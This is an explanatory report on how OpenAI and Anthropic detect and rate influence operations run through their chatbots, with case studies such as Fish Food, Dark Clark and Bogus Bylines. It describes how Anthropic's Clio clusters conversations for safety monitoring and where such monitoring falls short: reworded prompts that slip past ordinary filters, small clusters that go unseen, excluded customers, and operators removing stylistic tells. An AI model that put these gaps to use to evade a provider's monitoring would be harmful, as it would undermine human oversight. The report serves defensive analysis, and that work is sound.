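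An account's history can be just as revealing. In VAGue Focus, the operation that offered money for information about American policy, an X account called Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers. OpenAI found that someone had created it in November 2014 under another name, tweeted for three days and then left it silent until mid-2024. This pattern is typical of hijacked and repurposed accounts, so the followers may never have chosen to follow Focus Lens News. Shared infrastructure can also link a whole network, as web hosting did for LKM's fake news sites.

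Outsiders also supply leads. Four of the eight cases in the influence section of OpenAI's October 2024 report began with public reporting or other people's research: Meta's findings on Stop News, Microsoft's on the Iranian operation Storm-2035, Clemson University's on the Rwandan network, and press and social media coverage of a supposed Russian bot. OpenAI found the other four through its own investigations. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence cases in its September 2026 report through its own work. OpenAI supplied the tip for the Kenyan case, and the research group All Eyes on Wagner supplied the tip for a case in the Central African Republic.

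These numbers show that a provider with access to every prompt can miss an operation until an outsider points to it. A tip supplies information that the prompts often lack, such as a website's name or the identity of the person typing. The provider can then look for accounts that mention the site or produce its text, which is far easier than searching all political conversations. The numbers can't show whether providers have become better at finding operations unaided, because both companies chose which cases to publish.

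### Fish Food

The Fish Food case, which OpenAI reported in February 2026, contains nearly all of these signals. OpenAI banned a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian brand that publishes openly under its own name and has some 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. The ChatGPT accounts fed text to Rybar and to other accounts that declared no connection with it. OpenAI chose the case name because of this, as "Rybar" means "fisherman".

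The account signals were ordinary, much like those a translation bureau would produce. The users usually wrote prompts in Russian and asked for text in Russian, English and Spanish, and at least some of them were probably in Russia.

Two other signals connected the accounts to Rybar. OpenAI found text from the accounts on Rybar's Telegram channel, its website and a Rybar-branded X account in English. The main user also had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could offer to unnamed clients. The services included running X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual "investigative journalism" site about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. Another document proposed an election interference team, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

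Together, the posts and the documents make it probable that the user worked for Rybar or closely with it. An admirer could have copied Rybar's style, and a fantasist could have written the sales list, but it is much less likely that Rybar's own channels would have published that person's text. OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the proposals, so they may never have been carried out.

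OpenAI then exposed the covert part of the operation by matching ChatGPT's output to posts on X. The main user once asked for a batch of tweets in a single prompt and received seven. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account that declared no link to Rybar. To an outsider, the six tweets would have looked like similar opinions from six people, and nothing on X would have connected them to one ChatGPT user.

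On Telegram, too, four accounts posted four comments from another batch, and two of them quoted the other two. Readers would have seen one channel respond to another, though both texts had come from the same user. In August 2025 the user also pasted in an article accusing Germany of building a network of influence in Moldova. It came from REST Media, an outlet that researchers have linked to Rybar. He asked for a set of comments on the article, and three Telegram channels each posted one with a link to it.

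The six tweets shared an author, a prompt and a subject, so they formed a small natural experiment. The most popular had over 150,000 views, and the least popular had 57. On 26 January 2026, the account that posted the most popular tweet had more than 600,000 followers, and the account that posted the least popular had 827. OpenAI concludes that account size probably mattered more than the use of a chatbot to write the text.

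This reading is reasonable, though it rests on follower counts for only the top and bottom accounts. The larger account had roughly 700 times as many followers as the smaller one, but its tweet got more than 2,600 times as many views, so followers alone may not explain the whole gap. The tweets also differed in wording and may have differed in timing. But wording differences within one batch are unlikely to explain a gap that large, and all six tweets were AI-generated.

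OpenAI could not confirm how the text got from ChatGPT to the accounts, which also sometimes posted material that OpenAI's models had not written. Rybar may have controlled the accounts, or it may have sent suggested posts to sympathetic owners, with or without payment. The "network of amplifiers" in the sales list would fit either arrangement. The difference matters for anyone deciding what to do about the accounts, because a large account that belongs to a real person who accepts text from Rybar isn't fake, even if its readers are being misled.

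### How Clio groups conversations

The prompt behind Fish Food's seven tweets would have looked harmless by itself, since marketers ask for batches of posts every day. A provider has to compare many conversations to find accounts that are working together.

Anthropic's answer is a system called Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it sorts conversations by meaning:

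1. A model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, which the paper calls facets. One might be the task that the user wanted done. Software records simpler ones, such as the number of turns.
2. Software converts the description of the task into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Descriptions with similar meanings end up close together.
3. A method called k-means divides the map into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
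4. A model reads samples from each group, or cluster, and writes a title and a summary.
5. The system arranges thousands of small clusters under a few dozen broad headings. An analyst can then browse them and colour them by another facet, such as language or the share of requests that Claude refused.

In one case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic into a large cluster. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff examined the accounts, decided that they were engaged in coordinated abuse and removed them. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, the users had worded their prompts carefully, apparently to get past the normal filters. Software that looks for identical strings would have had difficulty matching these prompts, but Clio compares meanings, so it still places a reworded request near the original.

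This was commercial spam, and the paper has no equally clear example of a covert political campaign. The same method should still suit the "theme and variations" pattern, in which many requests mean the same thing. Anthropic says it used Clio in the investigations behind its spring 2025 report, which covered the influence service with over 100 personas. It combined Clio with hierarchical summarisation, which condenses conversations and then condenses the summaries, and with classifiers, which check individual requests and answers for harm. Anthropic doesn't say which of the three produced the first lead.

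When Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use Claude, the tool is meant to protect privacy, and it discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. This filter could hide a small operation. Tamkin and colleagues explain that for safety work, Anthropic removes the minimum size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster back to its accounts.

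Those staff then read the flagged conversations. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically for appearing in a cluster, because a cluster groups people by what they asked for, and some of them will have had good reasons for asking. Before the 2024 US elections, it used Claude to pick out conversations about American politics and ran Clio on them. Many clusters were benign, such as explaining the political system. Staff looked more closely at others and removed some accounts, mostly for general campaigning work, which Anthropic's rules forbid. Even a confirmed violation in a political cluster is therefore usually ordinary campaigning, such as writing a leaflet for a candidate, rather than running a network of fake citizens.

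Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test measured only sorting by topic, and the invented users were not trying to hide, so the result cannot be used to estimate what share of real operations Clio would find.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't establish a user's intention or track what happens after the conversation, and that it isn't useful for finding a single rare case of misuse. Anthropic also leaves some customers out of the analysis, including trusted organisations whose agreements bar it from retaining their data. A run that finds nothing suspicious therefore doesn't rule out misuse.

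Comparing conversations can reveal mistakes in checks on individual ones. Anthropic used Clio to look for clusters of conversations that its safety classifiers had flagged but that seemed harmless. These included requests for help with CVs, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A line about the damage a paladin's weapon does can look alarming if the surrounding text doesn't explain the game.

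OpenAI hasn't described an equivalent system in the same detail. In October 2024, it said its AI tools had cut some steps of an investigation from days to minutes, and that the work still needed human judgement throughout.

### Why detectors of AI-written text mislead

A provider can match a post to its own records of what its model wrote, while a detector of AI-written text can only estimate from the finished words whether a model produced them. People outside the company don't have those records, and many turn to detectors or to supposed signs of AI, such as frequent em dashes.

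Even a fairly accurate detector of AI-written text would flag many innocent people. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones (both rates are invented). If an operation generated 1,000 of 100,000 posts with a chatbot and people wrote the other 99,000, the detector would flag 900 of the operation's posts and 1,980 of the human ones. More than two thirds of its flags would be false, and that share would rise if the operation's posts were rarer.

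Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show which accounts were deceptive, because honest people use chatbots to correct their English or shorten a complaint. It would also have missed the large part of Spamouflage's output that people wrote.

Stylistic signs are no more dependable. Em dashes were common in human prose long before chatbots, and operators know that readers now look for them. The user behind No Bell, who wrote about African politics to serve Russian aims, sometimes asked for text without them. OpenAI found one of his articles on a Ghanaian news site with the em dashes removed and a sentence that had contained one garbled. An investigator who has the original text can use the garbling as a clue, but to anyone else it looks like poor editing.

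Providers can sometimes tell whether their own model made something. The Iranian operation Storm-2035 posted pictures about beauty and fashion among its political material. OpenAI checked them with a classifier for images made by its generator DALL·E 3, and the result indicated that they had not come from OpenAI's services. They could still have been photographs or come from another company's generator.

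In June 2024, a hoax convinced many people that they had found a Russian propaganda bot on X. During an argument with another user, an account posted what looked like an error message. It contained an instruction in Russian to argue in English in support of the Trump administration, and a notice that the account had run out of credits for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model.

OpenAI investigated after the post went viral and concluded that its models could not have produced the message. Someone had apparently written it by hand. It was formatted as JSON, but the syntax was invalid and the model's name was wrong.

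The same X account had in fact been posting text from OpenAI's models. In the days before the hoax, a user who was probably in the United States had generated argumentative replies about fantasy games, motorcycles and whether the Earth is flat. The user mainly told the model to be disagreeable. A detector that flagged those replies would have correctly identified AI-generated text, but its users would probably have taken the result as confirmation that the account was a Russian bot.

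One screenshot showed the original hoax post with five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further and prompted enquiries from journalists. OpenAI placed the hoax near the top of Category Three on the Breakout Scale. It attracted more attention than any real use of AI in OpenAI's October 2024 report. OpenAI thinks the story appealed to people partly because they already believed that Russian trolls were laughably inept.

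## How many people did the operations reach?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can say how many people the operations reached. A platform can count how often its users loaded a post, but the providers mostly see only the followers, likes, replies and sometimes views that are visible to anyone. Fake accounts can produce all of these. The providers also grade many operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (material confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six (material that leads to real-world action).

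### The ratings

The table lists OpenAI's ratings from May 2024 to February 2026 and four ratings that Anthropic published in September 2026. It does not include OpenAI's cases from June and October 2026.

| Reported | Operation | Provider | Category | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Sponsored Discontent | OpenAI | 4 | Wide readership of the Latin American news sites that ran its articles |
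| Feb 2026 | Trolling Stone | OpenAI | 4, low end | Some articles on Argentine news sites |
| Feb 2026 | No Bell | OpenAI | 4, low end | Some articles on African news sites |
| Oct 2024 | Russian "troll" hoax | OpenAI | 3, upper end | Viral on X and passed on elsewhere, but not amplified by mainstream media |
| Feb 2026 | Fish Food | OpenAI | 3, top end | Wide spread across social media |
| June 2025 | Sneer Review | OpenAI | 3, low end, if the engagement was real | Engagement on both X and TikTok |
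| Sept 2026 | Emirati operation | Anthropic | 3 | Activity across several platforms |
| Sept 2026 | Three Iranian state propaganda operations | Anthropic | 3 | Spread through channels sympathetic to the IRGC |
| Oct 2024 | A2Z | OpenAI | 2, top end | Several platforms, some replies from real people |
| June 2025 | Helgoland Bite | OpenAI | 2, upper end | Several platforms, little authentic engagement |
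| Oct 2024 | Stop News | OpenAI | 2, cut from 3 in Oct 2025 | No significant breakout; apparent partnerships probably fictional |
| May 2024 | STOIC | OpenAI | 2 | Limited ability to reach real people |
| Oct 2024 | Storm-2035 | OpenAI | 2, low end | Several platforms, no sign that real people shared it |
| Oct 2024 | Bet Bot | OpenAI | 2 | One platform, some real people responded |
| Oct 2024 | Rwandan election network | OpenAI | 2, "potentially" | One platform, hashtags that sometimes trended |
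| Feb 2025 | Iranian accounts serving both IUVM and Storm-2035 | OpenAI | 2, low end | Several platforms, no sign that real people shared it |
| Feb 2025 | Empowering Ghana | OpenAI | 2 | Several platforms, no sign that real people shared it |
| June 2025 | High Five | OpenAI | 2 | Several platforms, little sign that real people shared it |
| June 2025 | VAGue Focus | OpenAI | 2, low end, public activity only | Several platforms, little sign that real people shared it |
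| June 2025 | Uncle Spam | OpenAI | 2 | Several platforms, minimal engagement |
| Oct 2025 | Nine-emdash Line | OpenAI | 2 | Several platforms, minimal engagement |
| May 2024 | Bad Grammar, Doppelganger, Spamouflage, IUVM | OpenAI | 2 at most | No breakout into authentic communities |
| Oct 2024 | Corrupt Comment | OpenAI | 1 | One platform, no significant engagement |
| Oct 2024 | Tort Report | OpenAI | 1 | No effect on the posts it targeted |
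| June 2025 | Storm-2035, after its return | OpenAI | 1 | One platform, little sign that real people shared it |

Of these 30 cases, three are in Category Four, seven in Three, 13 in Two and three in One. For the other four, all from May 2024, OpenAI said only that none was above Category Two. Bet Bot was gambling spam and the Russian "troll" was a hoax about AI, so neither was really an influence operation. Without them, 19 of OpenAI's 24 cases are in Category Two or lower. Anthropic's four ratings are hard to compare with these, because OpenAI left Nine-emdash Line in Category Two even though it was active on X, Instagram and TikTok.

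A higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. Trolling Stone's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts drew fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI placed the operation in Category Four because regional news sites published some of its articles, but it gave no readership figures for them. OpenAI placed Fish Food one category lower, though some of its tweets had far more views than Trolling Stone's pages had followers.

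### Engagement with the low-rated operations

A2Z came close to Category Three, yet the most popular X account in OpenAI's sample had 222 followers. Most accounts had around 20, even though some had paid for X's blue checkmark. The Facebook post with the most reactions got 36. Real people occasionally replied, sometimes to contradict the fake account.

The Rwandan network posted thousands of tweets, but none of those OpenAI found had ten or more replies, likes or shares. Its hashtags occasionally reached the top ten trends in Rwanda, but the ruling party was also promoting one of them, so nobody outside X can tell how much the network contributed. When Storm-2035 returned in 2025, its tweets typically had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

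High Five's operators wanted to flood the comment sections of Philippine news outlets. They generated several hundred comments for one Facebook post by the broadcaster ABS-CBN, and that post received about 23,000 comments. Even if the operators posted everything they generated, their comments made up only a few per cent of the total.

Stop News did better with video than on X. By August 2025, a YouTube channel it ran had about 255,000 views across 50 videos. Its most popular TikTok video had 63,300 views, and its least popular had 87. Its main X account had 172 followers, and none of the account's posts had more than four reposts. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos further or that the media had cited them. Some of the views probably came from real people, but the scale gives little weight to views alone because it measures whether outsiders spread the material to new audiences.

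### How operators inflate their figures

Empowering Ghana presented itself as a youth initiative and supported Vice-President Bawumia in Ghana's 2024 presidential election. OpenAI linked it to DigitSol, a company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates. Empowering Ghana looked successful on Instagram, with around 900,000 followers and 30 to 32 comments under many of its posts.

The operators regularly asked ChatGPT for comments in sets of 30, and OpenAI sometimes found a whole set under one post, leaving at most two comments that real people might have written. According to Instagram's data, 54% of Empowering Ghana's followers there, about half a million accounts, also followed the same account about Australian legislation. It seems unlikely that half a million people are interested in both Ghana and Australian legislation. Empowering Ghana's 1,535 followers on X are probably a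 better guide to its popularity, but a client who received only the Instagram figures would have thought it was much more popular.

The ratio of likes to shares and comments can expose fake engagement even when nobody has the prompts. Sneer Review posted a Facebook video that had over 1,000 likes but only 21 shares and no comments, which OpenAI thought suggested fake engagement. OpenAI was also wary of the 25,000 likes on the operation's two TikTok videos, because the operators had written many of the comments themselves. It would lower the operation's rating if most of the likes and views also turned out to be fake.

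Investigators can overrate an operation as well as underrate it. OpenAI placed Stop News in Category Three because its websites appeared to have "information partnerships" with a Welsh school, a Yorkshire church and a Californian business association, which all seemed to have announced them on their own sites. OpenAI took this as evidence of contact with real communities. VIGINUM, the French agency, and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were likely fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the other organisations' sites without the administrators' knowledge.

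Operators also have reasons to exaggerate their reach to their own side. Posts are much easier to count than changed opinions, and an employee who must post 20 times a day can meet that quota without reaching any readers. Trolling Stone set this quota, and OpenAI wrote that the operation seemed designed to create the appearance of engagement rather than real engagement.

The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement wrote that his unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments, and some of those shares may have come from the unit's own accounts. The number of posts reflects how hard the staff worked but doesn't measure the audience.

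Sales documents can be even less reliable, because the seller is still trying to win the customer. VAGue Focus's operators described a system that used machine learning and automated data collection to find influential voices, run fake campaigns and recruit intelligence sources. OpenAI found activity that roughly matched this description, but it consisted of nine X accounts and one website.

Operators can also present their exposure as evidence of their impact. After Microsoft exposed Storm-2035, one of its operators asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that the exposure proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI did not find the article online. The Russian operators exposed in October 2026 looked for incidents they could claim as their own work.

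### Why cheap text did not bring readers

Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's chief investigator, says operators use chatbots in the middle stage of an operation. The October 2024 report he wrote with Michael Flossman describes operators who already had internet access, email addresses and social media accounts before they turned to OpenAI's models. They used the models to prepare material, which they still had to publish where people would see it. The models made the material easier to prepare but changed little about the work of distributing it. OpenAI's first influence report had also said, under the heading "Distribution matters", that AI-generated material needs distribution just as any other material does.

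An operator can use a chatbot to write a thousand posts with little more effort than ten, but the extra posts don't start with a larger audience if they come from a new account with no followers. Most of Corrupt Comment's accounts had no followers. High Five's TikTok commenters had zero to ten followers, and its Facebook accounts typically had no friends. Bet Bot's fake accounts had few followers, and many of those were other Bet Bot accounts.

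Operators can try to get around this by replying to someone famous, whose readers may scroll down to the replies. But the operators then compete with everyone else who is replying. Under posts by Navalny's associates, Russian replies from unrelated people usually outnumbered Corrupt Comment's English ones.

Platforms also remove accounts before they can grow. A chatbot can write a replacement account's biography in seconds, but the new account starts without the old one's followers. In the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the operator reported losing almost 200 accounts in the first few days. OpenAI found that the surviving YouTube videos had no more than four views each and that the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. Reddit's filters or moderators stopped two of Sneer Review's posts, while a third got 44 upvotes.

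An operator who wants readers sooner has to pay to reach them. Sponsored Discontent apparently bought newspaper space. Date Bait, a romance scam in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write social media advertisements and paid to show them to young Indonesian men who liked golf, yachts and fine dining. The platform's advertising system found these men, and OpenAI thinks the targeting was a key reason people responded.

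Buying an account with followers is a less reliable way to reach people. Focus Lens News, the apparently hijacked X account in VAGue Focus, had 17,000 followers but no significant authentic engagement. Some of Uncle Spam's accounts had thousands of followers, but most of their posts got few or no likes. Followers who are fake, or who followed an account for some other reason, have no interest in its new owner's views on tariffs. By contrast, many of the accounts that posted Fish Food's text had large audiences that apparently wanted this sort of material.

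Operators asked chatbots for help with distribution. Uncle Spam asked for the best times to post, and Nine-emdash Line asked for a TikTok growth strategy. The advice resembled what any marketing guide offers, and both operations still failed to attract much of an audience. Often the only accounts that replied to or reposted Nine-emdash Line's material were its own.

### How a post moves up the scale

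Suppose a group wants the residents of a port town to oppose a new fuel depot. It uses a new X account to claim that the depot has leaked into the drinking water, replies from forty of its other accounts, and buys 900 likes. Nobody else notices, so the operation is in Category One.

On Tuesday, the group copies the claim to a Facebook page and a TikTok channel that it also controls. The claim is now on three platforms but still has no outside audience, which puts it in Category Two.

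On Thursday, a mother in the town finds the TikTok video and posts it in a Facebook group for parents, where 60 people share it. Local anglers find the X post and start arguing about whether the fish are safe. Real communities on more than one platform are now spreading the claim, so the operation has reached Category Three.

On Saturday, the regional newspaper reports that the port authority denies any leak. The article calls the claim false but introduces it to thousands of readers, which puts the operation in Category Four.

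The group had finished using the chatbot on Monday. The 60 genuine shares helped raise the operation's rating, but the 900 purchased likes had no effect on it. From Thursday onwards, every step depended on somebody the group didn't control. If the mother had put her phone away, the operation might have stayed in Category Two.

The group could also have reached Category Four without any genuine shares if it had persuaded or paid the newspaper to publish the group's own article on Monday. All three Category Four operations in the table reached that category through articles on news sites, while their social media accounts attracted little attention.

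### What the ratings miss

Neither the scale nor view counts measure whether an operation changed people's minds. A Stop News video with 37,000 views, for example, may have persuaded many viewers or none.

This is a bigger problem for operations that aren't trying to persuade the public. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that his colleagues had provoked Hui Bo, a target on X, into angry replies and then filed thousands of complaints about them. He said they had also created dozens of accounts imitating Hui's, so that people searching for him would find the fakes. In late November 2025, OpenAI saw that X had restricted Hui's account and that a search for his name returned several impostor accounts. It couldn't confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction. If they did, the operation succeeded by shrinking someone else's audience, and it could have done so without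 reaching any audience of its own. OpenAI didn't assign this case a category.

Tort Report seems to have had a similar aim. Its operators generated complaints to use against Facebook and YouTube posts by independent Vietnamese media. The posts OpenAI checked were still online, so Category One fairly describes that failure. But even if the complaints had worked, the public might have seen just as little of the operation.

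A low rating may also reflect an early ban, since nobody can know how far the operation would have spread without it. OpenAI stopped STOIC's comments about the Indian election within 24 hours, and it described Sneer Review as still in its infancy. It thought A2Z was at risk of reaching Category Three, but the accounts it had identified went quiet for many weeks after the ban.

Early bans can't explain every low rating, though. Spamouflage had been publicly known for about five years when OpenAI rated it in 2024. OpenAI saw no significant breakout by Stop News a year after first reporting on it, and Storm-2035 scored lower after its return than before. Platforms had been removing accounts from all of these networks, but the networks still had time to find an audience if their material had been attracting one.

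Finally, investigators can count only the copies they find. One Iranian operator generated articles with ChatGPT and apparently rewrote them before publication. OpenAI had a model compare the meaning of the two versions, and the model rated one as very likely a rewrite of the other. A search for identical sentences could have missed the published article. Investigators can also miss posts that have been deleted. Stop News may have posted comments on Facebook and Instagram, but OpenAI couldn't check because Meta had already removed the operation's accounts there.

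Omitting a rewritten article on a popular news site is more serious than omitting accounts that a platform deletes within days. Those accounts have little time to reach readers, whereas discovering one such article could move an operation from Category Two to Category Four.

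## Which operations reached real audiences, and how?

Most of the operations that reached a real audience did so through organizations that already had one. Their operators got news outlets to publish their articles, tricked schools into staging events, or wrote for a radio station. KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared the campaigns in its two October 2026 cases and found that those that placed false stories in established outlets appeared to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. OpenAI had suspected the same of Sponsored Discontent, the Chinese operation with articles in Latin American newspapers, but could not tell how many people had read them.

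### A forged email to schools in Peru

OpenAI calls the Russian operation of October 2026 Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, an invented woman who supposedly ran its front organisation. It is the only operation OpenAI has placed in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, where a politician or other prominent person takes up the message. The operators targeted Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and other Latin American countries, and much of their material attacked Ukraine's reputation there.

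Their most successful story began with emails to schools. The operators posed as education officials in Lima and told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, according to Lautman in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. Bandera led a nationalist movement for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War. Ukrainian nationalists admire him, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

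According to the operators, some schools obeyed and sent back photographs. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported on one of the events, and a report then appeared in the Polish press. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI wrote that the fake "both fed on, and fed into" the historical tensions between Ukrainians and Poles.

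The evidence is stronger for the later events in this chain than for the earlier ones. The evidence for the emails and photographs comes from the operators' reports to their superiors. OpenAI confirmed that the articles appeared, but the operators claimed to have arranged the coverage, so Extra's article is not fully independent evidence that the event took place. The politician responded publicly.

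Everyone in the chain could have had an ordinary reason for their part in it. A school follows instructions from the education office, a journalist reports a strange event, and a politician comments on a story that suits his views. Nobody had to believe an unknown account on X. The operators also didn't need to change Peruvians' minds about Ukraine, because the story had its greatest effect in Poland, where many people already felt strongly about Bandera.

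ChatGPT's contribution seems to have been small. The operators used it mostly for internal reports, and AI-generated fake material made up a minority of the workload, according to KIOS. Many people could have written the letter in correct official Spanish without a chatbot. The letter's authority came from an email address that looked like an education office's. Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*, a Ukrainian account of OpenAI's findings, says the operators had set up the address for this purpose.

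The Polish response falls short of Category Six because a politician's suggestion isn't a policy. The school events are harder to place, because Category Six also includes concrete action, and a forged email apparently led some schools to hold events. But those events were a way of producing a story, and they were much smaller than the scale's own example, a party chairwoman's resignation.

### Ecuador and Bolivia

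The operators said they had also used a forged address in Ecuador, where they claimed to have persuaded schools to hold a ceremony swearing loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the private military company Blackwater. Glavcom reports that OpenAI found Ecuadorian news stories matching this claim, along with a denial from the education ministry.

In March 2026 the operators spread a fake recording in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. A TikTok video that month falsely claimed that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* also mentions misleading material about Ukraine's honorary consul in Panama.

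The Bolivian recording had more potential to cause immediate trouble. It circulated in May, during protests against the government. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off La Paz's water supply. The Bolivian government officially denied it, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian article that draws on NBC News.

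Official denials are useful evidence that a rumour spread, because officials rarely answer one they think nobody has heard, but they don't show how many people believed it. According to CNA, OpenAI said the campaign had prompted comments by politicians in a number of countries, and the denials in Bolivia and Ecuador may be among those comments.

A chatbot could help write the script for such a recording. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* quotes OpenAI as saying that the operation produced fake "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that investigators found some of this material online. But the operators chose the timing and the supposed speaker, a water company employee. The warning would probably have attracted less attention in a quiet month.

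### The Social Research Center

The operation's front organisation, the Social Research Center, presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Writing as Mia Clark, the operators hired local researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. According to Lautman, OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them containing original research.

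The operators could have been exaggerating their role here too, so OpenAI needed evidence that they ran the centre. The reports they had written with ChatGPT discussed staff salaries and whom to hire and fire. According to 24 Chasa, OpenAI concluded from these reports that the operators probably controlled the centre, rather than just working for it or watching it.

Employees who don't know their real employer are useful to an operation like this. An expert who checks on a researcher before an interview finds a real person who lives in the region, and the researcher can answer questions about the work honestly. The employees also can't reveal a Russian connection they don't know about. But the arrangement limits what the operators can ask for, since a researcher told to insert attacks on Ukraine into a report about Indian emigrants might wonder why.

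Perhaps so much of the research was original because the operators wanted to build the centre's reputation before using it for anything more openly political. KIOS reports that OpenAI compared the centre to a 2020 Russian operation, linked to the Internet Research Agency, that posed as an independent news outlet. That operation predates ChatGPT by about two years, so a front of this kind doesn't require a chatbot.

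OpenAI called the centre the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted, but that complexity isn't evidence of a large readership. The story that reached the European Parliament came from the forged emails, the one that drew a denial in Bolivia came from a fake recording, and neither depended on the centre's articles.

### The credit the operators claimed

The operators also took credit for events they had not caused, so an accurate description of an incident in their reports doesn't prove they were behind it. For example, they claimed credit for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Lautman notes that earlier reporting had linked both to Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Wagner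 mercenary group. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, has reportedly controlled the network since Prigozhin's death in 2023.

The operators of Dark Clark may have deserved part of the credit if they belonged to Politology; otherwise, they were claiming another group's work. They asked ChatGPT about Politology much more often than about any other Russian organisation, but people look up both their employers and their rivals, so this fits either explanation. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both sets of activity.

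The internal reports also helped expose the operators. Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher, told NPR that they were using AI as a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that doing so helped get them caught.

### Seven journalists who did not exist

OpenAI's other October case, Bogus Bylines, came from Iran. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to refine articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and had it draft emails offering the articles to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or syndicated between July 2025 and October 2026.

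The journalists were supposedly American or from other Western countries. One was "Ervin B. Hoskins", an American freelance writer with accounts on several social media platforms, according to Il Tempo. The outlets were small or medium-sized and mostly covered international affairs, geopolitics or the Middle East. The operators published more after the war began.

KIOS names two of the outlets, Middle East Monitor and Daily Kos. Middle East Monitor, which is based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News, and has since taken down their author pages. At Daily Kos, a progressive American site, one persona posted in the community section, where anyone who signs up can publish without staff review, so posting there was more like using a social media platform than placing an article in a newspaper.

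The total also includes syndicated copies, so the operators may have written considerably fewer than 100 articles. Even so, getting 21 articles by invented authors into one edited publication is a substantial success. Some outlets promoted the articles on their own social media accounts, which gave the operators access to followers they hadn't attracted or bought themselves.

The same operation also used ChatGPT to write comments about the war in English and Persian. Those comments typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many of them from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. Both were written with the same chatbot about the same war, so the quality of the AI is unlikely to explain the whole difference.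 The articles had outlets to distribute them, but they were also longer and better suited to readers interested in foreign affairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distribution. OpenAI also has no readership estimates for the articles or the outlets' posts about them.

AI probably contributed more here than in Dark Clark. Linvill thinks it helped the operators write in language that felt authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years ago. An editor who receives an article from a stranger has little to judge besides the writing, so fluent English matters more in a pitch than in a comment that nobody reads. A closer check could still have raised doubts, since in at least one case a platform's transparency settings showed that a persona's accounts were based in Iran.

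OpenAI thought the activity was consistent with a commercial firm running an influence campaign for a client, but it could not identify the firm. In their reports, the operators measured their social media results with a deceptive calculation, which would make sense if they were trying to impress a client.

### The International Burke Institute

The operators of the International Burke Institute (IBI) tried to use other people's credibility without going through editors. In August 2026, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute and said they very likely came from Russia. The institute's website dates from February 2025 and describes an "expert community" with a street address in Israel. In July 2026, the institute claimed that the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky were among its experts.

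The list also included at least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to Brandt in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The site also named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied.

Most of the institute's research was copied, and the operators sometimes credited it to people in unrelated fields. An article on migration governance that three researchers had written for the Migration Policy Institute appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The text read as competent scholarship because real scholars had written it, so readers would have noticed the problem only if they looked up the author or searched for a sentence from the article.

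The institute put most of its political message in its country reports, which it based on its own "sovereignty index". The index presented Russia favourably. In one report, the institute said that Donald Trump had arrived in Beijing with the world's highest sovereignty index and then voluntarily given up some of his country's autonomy. In another, it accused France's government of selling off the country in parts. The index made these opinions look like measurements, and the copied papers around it made the institute look qualified to produce them.

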